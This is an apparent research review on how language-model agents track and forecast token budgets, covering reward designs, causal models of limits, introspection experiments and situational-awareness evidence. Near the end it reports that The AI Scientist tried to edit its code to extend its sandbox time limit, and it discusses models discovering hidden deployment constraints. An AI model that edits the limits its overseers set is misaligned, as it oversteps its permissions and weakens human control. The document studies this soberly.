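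These agents quit because they misjudged whether more searching would help. An agent can also quit because it underestimates its allowance, as Cognition reported of Sonnet 4.5. Models in *BAGEN* made the reverse error: they knew their allowance but underestimated how much the rest of the task would use. In the examples below, an agent continues only if it estimates that its remaining allowance covers the rest of the task.

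| Error | Allowance, true and estimated | Cost to go, true and estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underestimates cost to go | 50,000 and 50,000 | 80,000 and 30,000 | Continues and runs out |
| Underestimates allowance | 50,000 and 20,000 | 30,000 and 30,000 | Quits a task it could have finished |
| Underestimates both by half | 50,000 and 25,000 | 70,000 and 35,000 | Stops, correctly |

The last agent makes the right decision because its errors cancel. If its developer gives it an accurate countdown, it will see that it has 50,000 tokens left, estimate that the task needs 35,000 more, continue, and run out. Correcting an agent's estimate of its allowance can therefore make its decisions worse if it still underestimates how many tokens the task needs. Because errors can cancel, a sensible decision to stop is also weak evidence that either estimate was right.

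### Training agents to stay within a budget

An agent can also learn to adapt to a budget without stating a forecast. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The main environment was AppWorld, where an agent writes code to carry out tasks in simulated apps. Each version of the agent had a budget of tokens, calls to the apps, or steps (turns of the model). The prompt gave the total budget, and the software reported how much remained after every step.

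The researchers compared eleven ways of rewarding the agent. The table shows the rewards for four of them and for training on task success alone. In the last two columns, the agent spends 50% more than its budget.

| Reward | Success within budget | Failure within budget | Success, 50% over | Failure, 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
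| Gate-Neg | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Dual | 1 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.75 to −0.25 |

Sigmoid-Gate subtracts a penalty that grows smoothly with the overspend. If c is the amount spent divided by the budget, a run over budget earns

r = R + 1 − 2σ(2(c − 1)),

where R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Dual combines a penalty for the size of the overspend with a fixed charge for overspending at all. Training raises that charge for any budget the agent exceeds in more than 5% of runs and lowers it when overspending is rarer.

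Even when shown their budget, the untrained models often failed to complete tasks within it. With 36 steps, the larger model succeeded within budget on only 37% of tasks and the smaller one on 19%. Training with the better budget rewards increased both success within budget and the share of runs that ended within budget without being cut off. The trained agents also did better with budgets they had not seen in training.

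No reward was best for everything. Across eight combinations of model, environment and type of budget, Dual came closest to the best method, trailing it by an average of 2.9 percentage points in success within budget. Gate, which gives no reward to a run that overspends, came second, trailing by 3.3 points. Gate-Neg generally kept agents within budget most often but trailed by 6.0 points, possibly because its heavy penalty made agents too cautious near the limit. Small differences in this ranking mean little, because most comparisons used a single training run per method, and in a separate check, three runs of one method differed by about ten points at some budgets.

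Part of the improvement came from agents combining more app calls into each step when they had fewer steps. Agents trained with three of the better rewards made about 1.9 calls per step when allowed ten steps, and about 1.5 to 1.6 when allowed 32. The prompt pointed out that combining calls saves steps, and an agent can do this whenever its allowance is small, without estimating how many steps the task will take. Agents also used more of each resource on harder tasks, but a difficult task can lengthen a run whether or not the agent foresees the extra work.

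The agents kept much of their advantage on ASTRA, a set of personal-assistant tasks they had not trained on. *BAGEN* found poor transfer, but it tested a different skill. Combining calls can save steps in many kinds of task, while forecasting resource use accurately depends on the particular task. Lamb and colleagues also adapted ASTRA to AppWorld's coding interface and tested only step budgets on it.

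The token-budget version comes closest to asking for a forecast. Its prompt tells the agent to decide before each step how many tokens it will use for reasoning and code, state that number on the first line, and keep to it. The agent is then told how many tokens the step used. The paper does not report how closely agents kept to their stated numbers, and none of the rewards depends on them. Even if the numbers matched closely, the agent may have written to fit its stated number, as with SelfBudgeter. The number also covers only text the agent controls, so an agent could keep to it on every step without foreseeing how many steps the task will need.

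## What separates a budget reading from a causal model of the machinery behind it?

An agent can read how many tokens it has left, estimate how many more it will need, and stay within its budget without knowing what produces the budget. A driver uses a fuel gauge in much the same way, heading for a petrol station when the needle drops without needing to know that a float in the tank moves it. A mechanic who knows about the float can also predict what the needle will do if the float sticks or someone cuts the wire behind the dashboard.

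### Three levels of causal question

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three levels. Association questions concern what one observation indicates about another, such as how likely it is that fuel is low if the gauge needle is in the red. Pearl writes this as P(y | x). Intervention questions concern the effect of changing something, such as how likely it is that fuel is low if a passenger pushes the needle into the red, written P(y | do(x)). Counterfactual questions concern how a case that has already turned out one way would have turned out under different conditions, such as whether a car that ran dry with a stuck gauge would have done so if the gauge had worked.

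Suppose a car's fuel is low on 5% of days and its gauge is accurate. When the needle is in the red, fuel is almost certainly low. If a passenger pushes the needle there on a random day, the chance that fuel is low is still 5%.

A causal model gives the right answer in both cases. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) formally defines a model in which each variable has a function that computes its value from its direct causes and some background factors, and the background factors have probabilities. An intervention replaces one variable's function with a fixed value and leaves the other functions alone. Pushing the needle cuts its link to the float, so nothing in the tank changes.

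Bareinboim and colleagues also prove that, for almost all such models, data from one level cannot settle every question at a higher level. A token limit shows why. Let L be the limit, U the tokens used and D the figure on display:

D = L − U.

One harness might end the run when the tokens used (U) reach the limit (L), and another when the displayed remaining budget (D) reaches zero. As long as the display is accurate, both end every run at the same point, so ordinary records can't be used to distinguish them, however many there are. If someone changes D from 5,000 to 50,000 during a run, the harness that checks U still stops the agent after 5,000 more tokens, while the one that checks D allows 50,000. With only records of accurate countdowns, a model has no basis for predicting which will happen.

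Training on budgets can leave the same gap. L1 and BudgetThinker always changed the stated budget and the rewarded length together, so their models could not learn what happens when the two differ.

Language models can also learn about causes from descriptions of how things work. They can often answer, in words, questions about interventions they have not encountered. Pearl wrote in 2018 that no learning machine then in operation could do this. A model may have learned from a manual that serving software counts tokens, just as a driver can learn from a book about the float in a fuel gauge. The model would still have to apply this knowledge to the system it is running on.

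### What a causal model of a token limit would contain

A causal model of a token limit would cover what sets the limit, what counts the tokens, what enforces the limit, what happens when the agent reaches it, and what would change it. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes all of these for an agent that repairs short programs. The table shows the paper's main setting and how much of it the agent's prompt disclosed.

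| Part | In the experiment | In the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the limit | The researchers, at 1,532 tokens, or about two attempts | The amount only |
| What counts the tokens | A ledger that adds the full context and the new output of every call | That all input and output count |
| What enforces it | A controller that blocks any call that might exceed the limit | Nothing |
| What follows | The run ends, and a program that arrives over the limit goes untested | In one variant, that the attempt ends |
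| What would change it | New settings from the researchers | Nothing |

An agent can have tokens left in its budget and still be unable to make another call, because the controller reserves 512 tokens for the reply before each call. If an agent has used 700 tokens of a 1,532-token budget, a countdown would show 832 left. But if the next call needs 400 tokens of context, the total could reach 1,612, so the controller blocks the call and the run ends.

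What counts toward the limit also varies. In the token-budget prompt of Lamb and colleagues, only the agent's own output counts, not replies from the environment. An agent with 10,000 tokens left could therefore open a 9,000-token file and use almost none of its budget. Under the ledger used by Nabi and colleagues, the same file would take up most of the budget on the next call and count again on every later one. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) gives input tokens less weight than output tokens because input costs less.

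*APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of accounting agents, sets its limit in money. For Grok 4.5, it converts a $5 budget into 1,041,660 tokens and puts that number in the prompt, along with an instruction to submit unfinished work for partial credit if the tokens run out. An agent can repeat the number and follow the instruction without knowing that the limit depends on the price of tokens. With a causal model, it could work out that halving the price would double the number of tokens.

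A causal model of the whole system would contain far more than a budget reading. It would include the chips and their memory, the tokenizer, the software that schedules requests, the network's layers, the company that sets prices, and how all of these affect one another. Nabi and colleagues, for example, ran their agents on ordinary processors with a 40-minute time limit. Faster hardware would leave the token limit unchanged but make the time limit less likely to end a run. Token counts and limits alone would not be enough to predict that.

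### Four abilities

Experiments on token budgets have tested several abilities that are easy to confuse.

| Ability | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reading a supplied number | Models use length tags, BudgetThinker's markers and Anthropic's usage line, with varying success |
| Forecasting one's own cost | Probes find a rough forecast that models state badly, SelfBudgeter's chosen budget is partly a forecast, and agents mostly underestimate |
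| Adjusting work to a limit | L1 follows a requested length, trained agents combine calls when steps are scarce, and Sonnet 4.5 hurries near its apparent limit |
| Predicting what would alter the limit | None of these experiments asked a model for such a prediction |

Estimating the length of finished text is similar to reading a number, except that the model has to produce the number itself. Effort settings, training to stop early, and external controllers such as DEER and BOSS don't belong in the table because none of them requires the model to track a limit.

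A model can have one of these abilities without the other. It might correctly explain how an output cap works and still overrun its budget because it can't predict how long its reasoning will be. A model trained like L1 might also keep to its budget without any representation of the software that enforces limits.

Forecasting token use can include some causal knowledge. A model can predict that an answer will take 2,000 tokens by association alone, because similar questions have had answers of that length. If it predicts that a direct proof would take 2,000 tokens and a search through cases 6,000, it is predicting the effect of its own choice. That prediction still covers only how many tokens the work would take, not how the token limit operates.

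### A signal with effects and a model of causes

If a passenger pushes a car's fuel needle into the red, the driver may turn off at the next petrol station. The needle's position is therefore an active representation, because it stands for the fuel level and changing it changes what the driver does, but it contains nothing about the float, the wire or the tank.

Steering experiments show that some signals inside language models can change what the models do. In *How Much is Left?*, pushing Llama's hidden states along the length direction changed how much it wrote. Cognition found a similar effect from a number outside the network when Sonnet 4.5 stopped taking shortcuts after its context window was made to look larger. Neither result shows that the model represents what produces the signal or what would change it.

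A model could also learn an accurate description of its token counter from documentation and never use that description while working. Steering wouldn't necessarily reveal this knowledge, but asking the model a well-chosen question might.

### Four test cases

A reasoning model that only reads its budget treats the displayed number as the limit, while one that understands the machinery treats it as the output of a counter that may be wrong and may not be connected to whatever ends the run. The two usually behave alike when the display is accurate, but they should differ in the following cases.

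A false countdown can distinguish the two if the agent has evidence against it. Suppose an agent's own log shows that it has used 20,000 of 100,000 tokens, but the countdown suddenly drops to 5,000. An agent that only reads the budget will rush to finish. An agent with a causal model will work out that its token use can't explain the drop, and check whether someone has cut the budget or the display is faulty. Without contrary evidence, it would believe the countdown too. Sonnet 4.5 may have had no evidence of Cognition's lower cap, so its behaviour doesn't show whether it has a causal model.

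Nabi and colleagues tested a false limit by stating the 1,532-token budget in some runs without enforcing it. The table gives results for Qwen3-Coder-30B, with 544 runs per condition.

| Condition | Programs repaired | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| Limit neither stated nor enforced | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Stated only | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Enforced only | 53.5% | 630 |
| Enforced, with an unrelated sentence in the prompt | 60.7% | 602 |
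| Stated and enforced | 57.9% | 609 |

When the agent was told of a 1,532-token limit that was not enforced, 121 runs continued until they hit a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, about 26 times the stated limit, compared with 136 runs when no limit was stated. The agent hardly adjusted to the number. But it may have been right to continue, because once it had passed 1,532 tokens and the software still responded, it had good evidence that nothing enforced the limit. The record would look the same whether the agent ignored the number or drew this conclusion, so researchers would have to ask it what it expects to happen next.

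The unrelated sentence raised the success rate under the enforced limit by 7.2 percentage points, and stating the limit did no better. A countdown after each turn also performed about the same as a neutral line, at 58.0% and 58.7%. Without such controls, researchers testing false countdowns could mistake the effect of extra text for the effect of the number. However, each reply could contain at most 512 tokens and had to include a complete program, which left the agent little to adjust. A larger reasoning model might respond quite differently.

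A harder test gives an agent two conflicting limits. Suppose it has 60,000 tokens left for a task, a cap of 8,000 on each reply, and a 20,000-token report to write. An agent that only reads the numbers will be cut off partway through the report if it follows the larger one, and will shorten the report needlessly if it always follows the smaller one. An agent with a causal model of the limits accounts for the cap resetting with each request while the task budget keeps falling, so it writes the report in three parts. It can also predict that a larger task budget would not lengthen any single reply.

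A third test removes the countdown midway. A gauge-reader may keep using the last figure it saw or behave as if there were no limit. A causal reasoner keeps subtracting its own use from that figure, because hiding a display doesn't normally stop the counter, and its estimate becomes less certain as it goes. It may still overrun if it misjudges its use, so researchers should ask the agent whether the limit still applies and also check whether it finishes within the limit. They should also include cases where the countdown disappears because someone has lifted the limit and noted this in the agent's context.

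In the last case, the agent can ask for more tokens. An agent that only reads its budget wraps up when it has 10,000 left. A causal reasoner compares the 10,000 with the number of tokens it still needs, works out which limit will stop it, and asks whoever controls that limit for more. This also requires a forecast, without which, Lin and colleagues point out, an agent can't decide when to request more resources. A request alone is weak evidence of causal reasoning, since training could teach a model to ask for tokens whenever a number gets low. A better test would offer an extension of the wrong limit, such as a larger context window when the task budget is about to run out. A causal reasoner would predict that the extension won't help, while a model acting from habit would accept it as a solution.

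An agent can predict what would change a limit without changing it. For example, it may know that a line in the harness's settings controls its budget and leave that line alone.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

The driver and the mechanic are extreme cases. A driver who has noticed that the needle rises when the car is parked on a hill knows something about the mechanism, and many mechanics couldn't design a fuel sensor. A model that gets better at handling budgets may also gradually acquire a causal model of them. Bareinboim and colleagues lend this some support. They consider a complete causal model out of reach in most practical settings, but show that a partial one, such as a diagram of which variables affect which, can answer some questions about interventions when combined with ordinary data.

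A model's causal knowledge can be partial. It might include the fact that compaction frees space in the context window but not the fact that compaction doesn't reset the task budget's count. Reading the countdown more accurately doesn't fill such gaps. A model could go from misreading one countdown in ten to never misreading any, and still be unable to predict what happens when someone edits the display. That prediction requires an experiment, a description of the mechanism or an assumption about it. It is therefore more useful to ask which causal links a model gets right than whether it has a causal model at all.

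The theorem concerns what data can establish, so a model could still guess correctly because most harnesses work alike. Researchers can guard against this by varying the harness design. A model that always assumes a separate counter will be right about a harness that checks U and wrong about one that checks D.

### Can language models predict interventions on themselves?

The closest experiments concern a model's internal computation, not its token limits. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) used activation patching, which replaces some of a network's hidden states with those from another input. For example, a model would normally continue "Paris is the capital of" with "France", but inserting states from "Rome is the capital of" may change the answer to "Italy". The researchers trained models to predict whether the answer would change and,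 if so, to what. In a second task, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and asked the model what would happen if the hint were removed.

The table shows how often a prediction about Qwen3-8B was correct in full.

| Model making the prediction | Replaced hidden states | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
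| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |

These predictions are about interventions, and the trained Qwen model did better than another model with the same kind of training. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own internals. The advantage may arise partly because a model can more easily interpret hidden states in a format it already uses. The researchers also acknowledge that the experiment isn't strictly self-explanation, because they trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict the behaviour of the original, which stayed unchanged. The low scores before training suggest that ordinary training doesn't give a model this ability in a form it can state.

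Other studies ask models to detect a change instead of predicting its effect. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal computation of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers had an AUC of about 0.5007, no better than guessing. A linear probe detected the change with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, and a model fine-tuned for the task was almost perfect. The information was therefore present, but models without that fine-tuning could not report it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) injected concepts into models' hidden states and found that models can sometimes answer questions about those states accurately, though it is unclear how this carries over to natural conditions. Even perfect detection would fall short of a causal model, because a model could notice a change without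 being able to predict its effect.

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) shows what learning a causal self-model could involve. The systems were small neural networks, not language models. Each disabled or replaced some of its own parts, recorded the effect on its performance, and learned to predict the effect of changes it had not tried. As the number of experiments on pairs of parts rose from 4 to 56, the average prediction error fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148. When Tomaszewski shuffled the records so that each change was matched with the wrong effect, the error was about five times as large.

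Testing pairs matters because one part can back up another, so that removing either alone does nothing but removing both causes a failure. Token limits can interact in the same way. If the window has room for 50,000 more tokens and the output cap is also 50,000, raising only one of them doesn't allow a longer output. Tomaszewski's networks learned to recognise backup parts but not, reliably, parts that work only in combination. Using the self-model to choose repairs was not significantly better than remembering which changes had worked.

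Researchers could train a language model on token limits in a similar way, by varying displays, counters and caps, then testing it on combinations it had not seen. The advantage Li and colleagues found for a model predicting itself might not appear, because the token counter, unlike hidden states, is outside the network. A different model given the same records should predict the counter's behaviour just as well.

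## Does tracking a budget lead to broader self-knowledge?

None of the experiments on token budgets asked a model what would alter its limit, but training on budgets might still teach it. A model that learns to use a budget well could learn what the budget depends on, and from there learn more about the system it runs on. The argument has four steps:

1. Training rewards a model for using its tokens well.
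2. Using tokens well rewards accurate prediction of the limits.
3. Accurate prediction eventually rewards a model of what produces the limits.
4. The model can then use that knowledge in other plans.

Someone who gives each of the four steps a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 24%. Models could also gain self-knowledge in other ways, so the argument could fail even if they turn out to know a lot about themselves.

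### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

Training often rewards good use of tokens. L1, BudgetThinker, SelfBudgeter and LACONIC lost reward during training for missing or exceeding a length target, but R1's training had no such penalty.

Using tokens well may not require predicting the limits. LACONIC's responses became shorter even though it was never shown a budget. The agents that Lamb and colleagues trained saved steps partly by combining calls when few steps remained. Training rewards the result, which a model can achieve through a simple habit instead of a forecast.

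Even where a forecast helps, a crude one may be enough. In their Warehouse environment, Lin and colleagues compared the agents' forecasts of remaining cost with a simple extrapolation,

R̂ = (Cₖ/k) × T − Cₖ,

where Cₖ is the cost after k turns and T is the total number of turns. If an agent has spent $40,000 in the first 4 of 12 turns, the rule predicts another $80,000. The agents usually beat this rule when forecasting storage space, especially early in a run, but the rule was often competitive when forecasting money.

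Accurate prediction rewards knowledge of causes only if the displayed number sometimes differs from the real limit. Suppose the display is wrong in a share q of training runs, believing a wrong display loses a reward of v, and checking the display costs c in every run. Checking pays when

q × v > c.

Checking the display can raise the reward only if the display is sometimes wrong. Suppose a wrong display makes the model lose the full reward of 1 for a correct answer, and training uses LACONIC's penalty with a budget of 2,000 tokens and a λ of 0.2. A check that takes the response 100 tokens over budget reduces the reward by 0.2 × 100/2,000 = 0.01, so it raises the average reward only if the display is wrong in more than 1% of runs. The threshold would be lower if the model could do some of the checking in its hidden states, which uses no extra tokens.

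Some training may include enough of these cases, for example if a developer trains a model in several harnesses that count tokens differently, compact the conversation at different points and change the caps. L1 and BudgetThinker did not include this variety in training. Even with it, a model might learn only a few exceptions, such as that the count is unreliable after a summary, without learning how the counter works.

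There is also little evidence that such knowledge would extend to other plans. Training agents to forecast resource use in one environment transferred poorly to another, and length probes trained on one dataset often failed on others.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, expect knowledge to spread much more widely. Their subject is situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, and its use of that knowledge. They argue that the rules of logic are the same for every subject, so a model that gets better at reasoning about medicine also gets better at reasoning about itself. They present this as a theorem, in which a large enough improvement in general reasoning must raise situational awareness.

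Sahoo and colleagues' theorem is weaker than it looks, because a network that learned to use a rule of inference on medical cases may not apply it to its own situation, even though the rule is valid in every domain. Whether it does is an empirical question, but they answer it with an argument instead of an experiment. The theorem also assumes that the model already has some premises about itself. A countdown supplies one of them, which suggests a simpler account of what budgets contribute.

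### Two simpler accounts

In one account, the model learns only to wrap up when the displayed number is low. Doing so earns nearly all the available reward, so training gives the model little reason to learn more. Most of the budget experiments fit this account, because their displays were accurate and their tasks never required the model to know where the number came from.

In the other account, a model learns about servers, context windows and operators from its training text, which can include programming manuals and developers' documentation. A model that had never worked under a task budget could still learn from Anthropic's documentation that compaction doesn't reset one. Tracking a budget would then add only a current token count. That count could still matter a great deal, because a model that has learned that a full window will end its run can't act on this until it can also tell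 that the window is nearly full.

There is some evidence that general training alone improves a model's information about its own output. Dong and colleagues compared models of different sizes within four families, including Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Within each family, probes of the larger models' hidden states were generally better at predicting features of the coming response, such as its length, even though the models had not been trained on budgets.

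### What tests of situational awareness have found

The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) was an early attempt to measure this broader knowledge. It divides situational awareness into three parts: knowing what kind of entity the model is and how it works, drawing plausible conclusions about its circumstances, and acting on both. Reading a countdown would fall under the second part and finishing on time under the third, but a model could do both without knowing what it is or how it works.

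*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews six studies of situational awareness, including the one that introduced this dataset. Three raters judged whether each study measured the right ability, whether it covered that ability fully, and whether its results would hold in other settings. Three of the studies found evidence of situational awareness. The other three, including the one with the best ratings, found evidence against it. The review calls it "weakly implausible" that near-future AI will have this ability.

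The main difficulty is that a model can pass many of these tests without examining itself. It may recognise a public benchmark from its training text, or repeat a description of itself that it learned in training. Scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset also correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so they may partly measure general ability.

A different reading of the evidence would reverse the review's conclusion about situational awareness, but not its conclusions about the other seven properties it assesses. The reviewers also stopped searching for studies in August 2025, so their conclusion is weak evidence about current models.

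### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

A model may describe itself correctly using information that any observer could have. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether models have anything more:

1. They recorded how a model, such as Llama 70B, answered many prompts.
2. They trained it on 30,000 questions about its own answers, such as what the second character would be or whether the answer would be an even number.
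3. They trained a second model, such as GPT-4o, on the same number of questions about the first model.
4. They asked both models about the first model's answers to new kinds of prompts, without letting them reason in writing.

If the first model did better, it probably had information about itself that the training examples did not contain. The last row of the table comes from a separate test of whether Llama would change its answer when the user challenged it, for example by asking "Are you sure?"

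| Behaviour to predict | Model predicting itself | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B's answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o's answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Llama 70B changing its answer | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

The first two rows are good evidence of some self-knowledge, because each model predicted itself better than the other model could. More training examples did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving meaningfully after 10,000 examples.

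The failures are more relevant to token budgets. After the same kind of training, models predicted the length of their own responses no better than if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally simulating its next few words, which would work for a one-word answer but not for a long one. If so, this kind of self-knowledge would do little to help a model estimate how many tokens a task will take.

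Binder and colleagues also tested the trained models on the Situational Awareness Dataset. The models improved on one task, which resembled their training, but showed no consistent improvement on the others. The last step of the stepping-stone argument requires training on one kind of self-knowledge to improve other kinds, and in this test it mostly did not.

Later studies disagree about whether models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, discussed above, found that they do. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how changes to a prompt would affect an answer. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. But in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its own behaviour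 were more useful for predicting that behaviour than explanations from other models, including stronger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the evidence mixed.

A model's advantage in predicting itself may not come from introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models trained on different data may differ in ways that make one better at predicting itself. Broader self-descriptions look even weaker. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that models describe themselves in generic terms, and that more capable models are no better at describing how they behave across different contexts.

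*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a test closer to token limits, using sampling temperature, a setting in the serving software that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. A model writes a sentence at a low or high temperature and then judges which it was. Other models make the same judgement from the prompt and the sentence. If they do equally well, the first model may only have noticed how odd its sentence was. A token cap would be even harder to detect from the text, because it doesn't affect the text until it ends the run.

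### Can a model notice a change in its hidden states?

Researchers can also test whether a model notices changes to its hidden states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded hidden states after a request to "Tell me about" each of 50 words, then subtracted the average for other words to get a direction for each word. He told Claude models that he might inject a thought, added one of these directions to the hidden states in some trials, and asked the models whether they detected anything.

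With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the word in about 20% of trials. It made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. Reports counted only if they came before the model mentioned the word, so it could not have learned of the injection by reading its own output. The injections also didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions, which rules out a general push towards agreement.

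The prompt mattered, though. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the injected word. For self-knowledge to help with other plans, a model would need to use it without such a prompt.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reproduced the effect in open models and traced it to two groups of internal features. One group responds to the injection and suppresses the other, which favours the answer "no". The paper also tested when the ability arises during training. Models trained only to continue text reported an injection about as often when there was none as when there was one. Training on pairs of better and worse answers helped, but fine-tuning on good answers did not.

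This is the best evidence that self-knowledge can emerge as a by-product. The answer pairs didn't have to come from any particular subject area, so the ability didn't depend on training about introspection. But the effect was small. After training on 5,000 pairs, one model's detection rate was 14.4 percentage points higher than its false-alarm rate, and it both detected and named the injected concept in only 7.0% of trials. The study didn't test training on token budgets.

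Models may also detect more than they report. When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma3-27B, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) similarly found signs of detection in the probabilities that models assigned to possible answers, even when their actual answers denied an injection. Length forecasts show a similar gap, since probes can find rough forecasts that models state badly.

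Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether detecting an injection amounts to introspection. If every trial is either normal or altered, a model only has to notice that something is odd. They added trials in which they left the model's hidden states unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections too. When the researchers let them answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, neither model could reliably distinguish prompt manipulations from injections.

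Singh and colleagues found a different problem in experiments where models learned to predict labels derived from their own hidden states. Simple classifiers that used only the input text did as well as the models, so the task didn't require access to hidden states.

Their criticism is compatible with the internal mechanism found in open models, which could be a real detector that responds to anything unusual. Singh and colleagues could not run their test on the Claude models, because only Anthropic can alter those models' hidden states.

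A similar experiment could test a model's sense of how much it has left to write. Researchers could steer its hidden states towards a longer remaining length, ask it for a forecast, and compare the result with runs where the prompt merely describes the task as long. If the forecast changed in both cases, that would be weak evidence of introspection.

### Working within a limit and acting on it

An agent can work within a limit, by shortening a report or combining tool calls, or act on the limit itself, by requesting an extension or editing the setting. Acting on the limit can require very little self-knowledge, even though it may look like a sign of more.

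*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system from Sakana AI and university researchers that automates machine-learning research. It proposes ideas, runs experiments, and writes and reviews papers. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the system could edit its experiment code inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with a fixed time limit for each run. It tried to edit the code to extend the time limit instead of making the code faster.

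The system only needed to know that a larger number in the code should allow a longer run. It did not need a model of itself, because the limit applied to the running time of an experiment, not to the language model's tokens, and a programmer reading the code could have suggested the same edit. Programmers often raise time limits, so the model had probably seen many examples in its training text. Stronger evidence of a self-model would come from a case where the limit applied to the model itself and the solution was not a common programming habit.

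*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concludes that the models tested do not reliably discover and exploit hidden constraints on their deployment, though a model with some awareness of its situation could still fail because it lacks persistence or skill with tools.

### Should developers show a model its budget?

Developers can show the model a countdown, enforce a hidden limit outside the model, or combine a hidden limit with a single notice near the end.

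| Arrangement | How the work ends | Control of cost | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden limit | The software may stop the model mid-task | Firm | Nothing until it stops |
| Advisory countdown | The model can save its work, but may rush | Depends on the model | How many tokens remain |
| Hidden limit with a late notice | The model has time to save its work | Firm | That the end is near |

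The best reason to tell a model its budget is to let it finish properly. This matters more on a long task than on a single answer, because the model may have more to tidy up.

It is less clear that a countdown improves the work itself. The Budget Tracker helped search agents only slightly, Nabi and colleagues found no gain over a neutral line of text, and Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts near its apparent limit.

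An outside controller is better for limiting cost, because the model cannot exceed the controller's limit. It also adds no numbers to the prompt, so a developer can change the budget without losing the savings from prompt caching.

A late notice can combine firm cost control with an orderly finish. Suppose saving the work takes at most s tokens and an ordinary step takes at most m. The controller should allow another ordinary step only while at least

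s + m

tokens remain. If saving takes 3,000 tokens and a step can take 8,000, the controller should tell the model to finish once fewer than 11,000 tokens remain. At least 3,000 will then be left for saving, even if the last step was as long as possible. This works only if the controller also limits the size of tool results, and it requires no forecast from the model.

Showing a model its budget during training affects its self-knowledge more than showing it during use. A countdown shown to a deployed model changes its context but not its weights, so the model loses what it learned from the countdown when the context is gone. The countdown could have a lasting effect only if developers later trained a model on transcripts that include it. Developers who want to avoid building this knowledge could leave budgets out of training and still show them to the finished model. The model might then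 use the budget badly, as Qwen3-4B did with length tags before it saw a worked example.

Hiding a budget would also do little to limit a model's knowledge if most of it comes from training text. The model could still have information about how token limits usually work, but not about how close it was to reaching one.

### What would count as evidence?

A direct test would train three copies of one model on the same tasks. The first copy would see no budget, the second an accurate countdown, and the third countdowns from many harnesses, some of them faulty. Researchers would then ask all three to predict the effects of changes their training had not covered, such as a higher sampling temperature, a different output cap or a compacted conversation.

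| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Both budget-trained copies predict these effects better than the first | Tracking a budget leads to broader self-knowledge |
| Only the copy with varied and faulty countdowns does better | Budget tracking leads there if training separates the display from the limit |
| The budget-trained copies improve only at using familiar countdowns | A cheap indicator is enough |
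| All three predict the effects equally well | The knowledge comes from training text |

A fourth copy, trained with shuffled countdowns, would be another control, showing whether any improvement came from the numbers or just from the extra text. The improvement would also have to be broad, because better performance on one task that closely resembled the training, as in the study by Binder and colleagues, would be very weak evidence of broader self-knowledge.

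If all three copies did well, researchers would still need to determine how much of the model's knowledge came from documentation and how much from working under limits. They could train a small model on text with every description of token limits removed, then train it to work under varied budgets. If it could then predict the effect of editing its countdown, that knowledge could not have come from documentation.
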